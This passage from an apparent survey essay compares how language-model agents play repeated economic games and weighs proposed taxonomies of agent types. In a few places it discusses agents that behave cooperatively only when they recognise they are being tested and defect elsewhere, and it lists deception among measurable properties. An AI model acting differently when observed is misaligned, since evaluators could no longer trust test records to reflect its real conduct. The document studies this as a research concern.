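| Unfair (one player can always come out ahead) | 0.836 | 0.812 | 0.641 |
| Cyclic (no stable outcome) | 0.806 | 0.749 | 0.634 |
| Biased (both gain by matching but prefer different options) | 0.798 | 0.794 | 0.632 |
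| Second-best (both do better by settling for their second choice) | 0.763 | 0.735 | 0.486 |

GPT-4 came first in every family, while Claude 2 beat Llama 2 in five families and lost to it in the easiest one. Comparisons between families are less informative, because the highest score both players can reach together differs between games. In a win–win game, both players can get their maximum in every round. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, exploiting a cooperator earns 10 points and mutual cooperation earns 8, so two players who always cooperate score only 0.8 each.

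The researchers looked more closely at two games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-4 met a player that defected once and then always cooperated. Like Grim, GPT-4 never cooperated again after that defection. Its behavior hardly changed when the researchers reordered or renamed the options, added a cover story or made the game longer.

In the Battle of the Sexes, two players score only if they choose the same activity. Football gives one player 10 points and the other 7, and ballet does the reverse. GPT-4's co-player alternated between the activities, as people often do, but GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite. This earns GPT-4 50 points over ten rounds, while alternating in step with its co-player would have earned it 85.

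GPT-4 did not play like a competent selfish player, who would have taken the 85 points, though a designer who had seen only the Prisoner's Dilemma might have classified it as selfish. GPT-4 could predict the other player's alternation from round five onwards but didn't act on it. When the researchers had it predict the other player's move before choosing, it began to alternate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it became more forgiving when the prompt mentioned that the other player could make mistakes. "Stubborn" and "unforgiving" therefore describe GPT-4 only under some prompts.

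### One model's profile at three game lengths

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, used only the Prisoner's Dilemma and varied how long matches were likely to last. They ran seven tournaments, most of which began with two copies each of ten classic strategies and two language models. Each match had a fixed probability of ending after each round. The prompt told the models this probability and instructed them to maximise their total score. Each tournament had five phases, and strategies that scored well in one phase gained copies in the next.

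They described each model by the four numbers of a memory-one policy. The table gives these numbers for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. CD again means that the model cooperated and its co-player defected.

| Model | Chance of ending after each round | All moves | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 10% | 85.2% | 99.2% | 3.4% | 20.2% | 8.3% |
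| Gemini | 25% | 76.8% | 98.1% | 1.7% | 12.8% | 12.2% |
| Gemini | 75% | 2.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 10% | 87.6% | 99.2% | 15.5% | 33.3% | 8.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 25% | 87.1% | 99.5% | 18.5% | 55.9% | 16.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 75% | 95.7% | 100% | 16.7% | – | – |

Gemini's profile did not persist across tournaments, although Payne and Alloui-Cros call these profiles distinctive and persistent "fingerprints". Gemini looks much like Grim in the tournaments with longer matches and is almost Always Defect in the tournament with the shortest matches. A policy type measured in one tournament would have completely failed to predict its play in another.

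A type defined by preferences works better here. Defecting against a cooperator earned 5 points in these tournaments. If we ignore the cap of 30 rounds, always cooperating with Tit for Tat earns 30 points on average when the chance of the game ending after each round is 10%, and always defecting earns 14. When the chance is 75%, cooperating earns 4 and defecting 5.3. We would expect Gemini's shift from a player that prefers more points and accounts for the odds. GPT-4o mini cooperated most when cooperation earned the least. It had disappeared from that tournament by the third phase, while Gemini grew from 2 copies to 16 out of 24.

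The ranking of the two companies' models by cooperation was more stable than the profiles. OpenAI's model cooperated more than Google's in all seven tournaments, including two with older versions. However, the researchers ran each tournament only once, and most matches in the shortest condition ended after one round, so some of the percentages in the table come from very few moves.

### What an average cooperation rate hides

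*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. In games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation ranged from 1.5% of moves for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The models differed much less in coordination games, where their success rates ranged from 0.62 to 0.85.

That agreement is hard to interpret, because the coordination games included matching pennies, in which one player wants to match and the other doesn't. The range in cooperation also makes it risky to generalise about language models as one class. The textbook-style overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes them as surprisingly cooperative in games that reward self-interest, but that description doesn't fit GPT-5 Nano.

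Models with fairly similar average cooperation rates can behave differently at the end of a game. The models knew that matches lasted ten rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 56.2% of all rounds and stayed above 54% through round nine, but it never cooperated in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9% of the time in the last round. Affonso suggests that the Claude models may value cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that they may not be applying backward induction. Which explanation is correct would matter to a co-player that could choose when to stop.

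Affonso also sorted the models into four classes by how often they cooperated after the co-player cooperated and after it defected. The table gives examples and adds Tit for Tat for comparison.

| Agent | Class | After cooperation | After defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Strict reciprocator | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | Strict reciprocator | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Grudge-holder | 77.5% | 2.8% |
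| GPT-5 Nano | Unconditional defector | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Anti-reciprocator | 14.3% | 22.2% |
| Tit for Tat | – | 100% | 0% |

The line between strict reciprocators and grudge-holders is unclear. Grudge-holders are supposed to forgive less, but GPT-4.1, classed as a strict reciprocator, forgave less often than Gemini 3 Pro, classed as a grudge-holder. Tit for Tat never cooperates immediately after its opponent defects, so by this measure it holds a grudge. It differs from Grim only after DC, when the player has defected and its opponent has cooperated. Tit for Tat then cooperates, while Grim keeps defecting. Affonso's rates combine DC with CC (mutual cooperation), but Payne and Alloui-Cros report DC separately.

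The averages also depend on who the co-players were. Nine of the more capable models, including Claude Opus 4.6, played only against fixed programs such as Tit for Tat, and only once in each combination of game and opponent. The other 16 also played each other. Affonso reports that Anthropic's small Haiku models cooperated about 40% of the time and its larger models about 70%, and suggests that more capable models may be more cooperative. But Tit for Tat could produce both figures against different co-players. Over ten rounds, it cooperates every time with Always Cooperate and only once with Always Defect, so it would average 40% if a third of its co-players always cooperated and the rest always defected, and 70% if two thirds always cooperated.

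The most important question for a taxonomy is whether cooperation in one kind of game predicts conduct in another. Affonso reports that models demanded between 32% and 51% of the total in bargaining games, regardless of how cooperative they were, and concludes that cooperativeness and bargaining demands are independent. But Affonso also reports that Anthropic's models, which were among the most cooperative, demanded 32% to 41%, and that OpenAI's newest models demanded more, so a weak relationship is still possible. Measuring it would require the correlation across all 25 models, with every model facing the same opponents.

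### Wording, language and conversation

All of Affonso's main results come from one neutral description of each game. Other studies have changed the description but kept the payoffs the same. In *Same Game, Different Story*, Gharagozlou (2026) reanalysed an earlier experiment in which GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 played four games, described either as business or as sharing between friends, and found that the models' choices could change with the story. This is compatible with Akata and colleagues' finding that cover stories didn't make GPT-4 more forgiving, because they tested one reaction to one opponent, and a model can keep that reaction while changing how often it cooperates overall.

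The language of the prompt can also affect how an agent behaves. According to *Can LLMs effectively provide game-theoretic-based scenarios for cybersecurity?* (2025), GPT-4o was among the models whose results varied least between languages, yet some GPT-4o players cooperated more in French than in Arabic or Mandarin. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) treats this as part of a wider problem in which measurements of these models often depend on procedural details that nobody meant to study.

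Letting agents communicate can change how steady they appear. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), four small models played four repeated games under six descriptions. Without communication, they changed their action from one round to the next 63.8% of the time on average. This fell to 18.9% when the players could exchange a single sentence before the game. A designer who tested the models only without communication would have classified them as erratic and might have planned badly for a negotiation.

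### Properties behind the behaviour

A better taxonomy might describe what produces the behaviour. Cecilia Tilli proposes such a taxonomy in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, which draws on a 2025 workshop and lists 27 properties in five clusters.

| Cluster | Examples of what to measure |
|---|---|
| Fundamental motivational drivers | Altruism, spite, how much the agent values later rewards |
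| Modelling itself and others | Predicting other agents, judging whom to trust, assumptions about strangers |
| Communication and commitments | Keeping promises, making credible statements, threats, deception |
| Normative intelligence and behaviour | Recognising and following norms, punishing those who break them |
| Strategic intelligence and behaviour | Pursuing goals, finding equilibria, resisting exploitation |

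Many of these properties can be either a *capability*, what an agent is able to do, or a *propensity*, what it tends to do. An agent may be able to deceive but rarely do so. Another may never deceive because it can't, and a more capable version of it might start.

Tilli gives four reasons for not relying on simulated games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma:

- Simple games may not tell us about complex situations, while in complex games it is hard to separate cooperativeness from general reasoning ability.
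- Language models respond to the wording of a game, and have probably read about the famous ones in training.
- A model that isn't good at pursuing goals may cooperate by mistake, which could falsely reassure people.
- Models may behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested.

GPT-4o mini illustrates the third reason. In one of the tournament moves that Payne and Alloui-Cros quote, it noted the 75% chance that the game would end and still cooperated because this could build trust. That looks more like poor reasoning than generosity, so its high rate of cooperation is a bad guide to what a more competent successor would do. This reason applies less to Gemini 3 Pro, which defected exactly when retaliation became impossible. The second reason rests partly on the experiment with business and friendship stories that Gharagozlou reanalysed, so it and the reanalysis are not independent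 evidence. The models in that experiment are also old.

The alternative is to measure whether an agent has a property, using many different tasks, and to study how that property affects interactions between agents. If both succeed, a designer can predict behaviour in a game that nobody has tried. An agent's attitude towards the co-player's payoff was meant to allow such predictions. It did so for a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma but not for the Stag Hunt, where players also need to know what to expect of each other. Tilli's list accounts for these expectations by including an agent's "baseline assumptions" about others, so it is closer to a Harsanyi type than to a list of motives.

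*Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI* (2026) gives some evidence on how agents' properties relate to their behaviour. The researchers set five traits at levels from 1 to 5 and recorded choices in ten game roles, with ten choices per level from each of five models. More altruism led every model to give or invest more in four roles, including those in a simple division of money and a public fund, but had little effect in the Bomb game, which tests willingness to take risks. Strategic sophistication had little effect in most games but strongly lowered guesses in the game where players guess a fraction of the average guess, as the level-k model predicts.

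So a trait can affect behavior in several games and have no effect where it is irrelevant. But the researchers assigned these traits through instructions, and the models may only have understood what an altruistic person would do. A test of the proposal would measure the altruism a model shows without such instructions, use it to predict results in other games, and check whether that prediction is more accurate than one based on the average model.

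Tilli admits that the approach may be sensitive to how researchers specify the properties. If they overlook a property or define it badly, earlier results might become useless. For example, a single score for following norms would not distinguish an agent that follows them only to avoid punishment from one that also follows them when nobody can punish it. An agent can also show a property in one group but not in another. Tilli therefore keeps simulated games as a check on whether agents with known properties interact as predicted.

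Work on levels of reasoning is another reason to be cautious about inferring an agent's properties from its behaviour. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found that changing a model's settings could partly reproduce the spread of human choices in two games, but not the reasoning behind them.

### General profiles

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, describe agents in a way that doesn't depend on any game. They rate each agent from 0 to 5 on four dimensions:

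- *autonomy*, how far it can act without direction or oversight;
- *efficacy*, how much it can change its environment, with more weight on the physical world than on a simulation;
- *goal complexity*, how well it can break a goal into parts and balance them;
- *generality*, how many kinds of task it can do.

| Agent | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
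| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

None of the four dimensions measures how an agent treats others. A negotiating program that always gives in and one that always makes threats could have the same profile, although the best responses to them are very different. This omission is not a flaw, because the framework is meant to help regulators decide how much oversight an agent needs.

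Two parts of the profile still bear on strategy. Efficacy helps to show which actions an agent can take, and Bergemann and colleagues include those actions in their definition of a type. Goal complexity suggests how far ahead the agent can plan, as the capability types for teammates did. Both also indicate how much a designer could lose by misjudging the agent. A wrong guess about a self-driving car at a junction can do far more harm than one about a chatbot.

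Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that the same underlying model can have very different profiles depending on its tools and where people deploy it. They ask when one agent becomes a different agent, and recommend reassessing agents regularly in each deployment.

### Model, instructions or system

A designer who expects to deal with Gemini needs to know what instructions it has received. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) asked three models for strategies under either a "collective" or a "selfish" prompt. Every model's collective strategies cooperated substantially more than its selfish ones. In a game about paying into a public fund, the prompt also changed how the models ranked by cooperativeness. Gemini's selfish strategies were far more cooperative than the other models' selfish ones in every round but the last, while its collective strategies were less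 cooperative than theirs.

A model is therefore better described as a distribution over policy types than as a single type. If *m* is the model and *s* its instructions, the probability that it behaves as type θ is

P(θ | m) = Σ P(s | m) · P(θ | m, s),

where the sum runs over the instructions that users might give. Tests can estimate the second factor. The first depends on users, and experiments on the model can't reveal it.

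The value of knowing a model's instructions depends on the game. Suppose a model plays Tit for Tat under collective instructions and Always Defect under selfish ones, and half its users give each kind. In the ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, the designer should choose Tit for Tat, which averages 19.5 points, and knowing the instructions would raise this only to 20. In a single round of the Stag Hunt, the designer should defect, which averages 2.5 points, and knowing the instructions would raise this to 3, a gain of 20%. A designer can rely on the model's name alone when the best response is nearly the same under any instructions.

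Sometimes knowing an agent's model and instructions isn't enough to classify it. In *How Behavioral Structure Shapes Agent Strategy in Language-Based Economic Games* (2026), five agents that combined fixed economic rules with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 played 298,357 games of bargaining, negotiation and persuasion. If the model's answer was missing, invalid or over budget, a rule chose the move instead. Testing Claude alone could therefore misclassify these agents, because Claude may not have chosen all their moves. The rules could also choose more of the moves when the service is busy, so the system's behaviour could change while its parts stay the same.

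The deployed system is the natural unit for a designer, because that is what the agent interacts with. It is also the hardest unit to identify from outside, since its instructions and fixed rules are usually private. Strategic equivalence suggests an answer to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's question that suits designers: a changed system counts as a different agent if the change alters the best response to it.

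### Copies, new versions and recognised tests

Many AI agents run on the same few models, so their types are often correlated. Suppose ten co-players each have a 50% chance of defecting. If they are independent, all ten will defect in about one game in a thousand. If they are copies with the same instructions and always act alike, all ten will defect in half the games. The average number of defectors is five in both cases, but an agent that can survive a few defections but not ten needs to know which case it is in. Copies also make records misleading, because a thousand games against one widely used system provide a lot of evidence about that system but little about the next one.

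Developers may replace a model everywhere at once, and the new version may behave differently. In Affonso's tests, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini, and rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. All four were among the 16 models that played each other, so different opponents are a less likely explanation than for the Claude models. A designer should treat a new version as a new agent that may resemble the old one, and widen the prior to match. Developers have released further versions since these tests, so the figures are better evidence that behaviour changes between versions than of how current models behave.

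Suppose one agent plays Tit for Tat everywhere, while another plays it in tests and defects elsewhere. If both recognise the tests, their records will be the same, however many tests researchers run. The standard games are especially easy to recognise because they were probably in the models' training data. Tilli argues that researchers can sometimes disguise a test of a single property more easily than a whole simulated dilemma. Records from real use would also help, if developers or users share them, but by then a badly behaved agent may already have done harm.

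### Shared taxonomies or one per setting

The practical argument for a shared taxonomy is that testing every agent in every setting would take too much work. Testing 25 models in 38 games with six descriptions of each game would require 5,700 combinations, even without varying the co-players or the instructions, and new model versions would soon make many of the results out of date. A designer entering a new market may have no relevant tests at all. Even a rough description from other settings, such as that one system keeps its promises and another exploits trust, could then help. A shared taxonomy would also give developers and regulators common terms for comparing agents.

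A taxonomy built for one setting can be smaller and more accurate than one built for many. The designer can test co-players with the real payoffs, likely instructions and usual means of communication, then group together the co-players that call for the same response. The designer doesn't have to fit behavior into general categories, for example by deciding whether refusing a low price counts as defection. But the groups may become useless when the payoffs or the agents' versions change, and they provide no information about an agent missing from the records.

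A designer can use the shared taxonomy as a prior and correct it with local observations. Suppose tests in other games suggest that a system will cooperate 80% of the time, but it cooperates in only 5 of its first 20 rounds in the new setting. If the designer gives the outside tests the weight of 10 local rounds, the estimate becomes (8 + 5)/(10 + 20), or 43%. With the weight of 1,000 rounds, it would still be 79%. The right weight depends on how well such tests have predicted behaviour in new settings. For levels of reasoning in people, the weight would be close to zero between different families of games. For AI agents, researchers could estimate it by measuring systems in one set of games and checking how well the results predict the same systems' play in another, with the same instructions.
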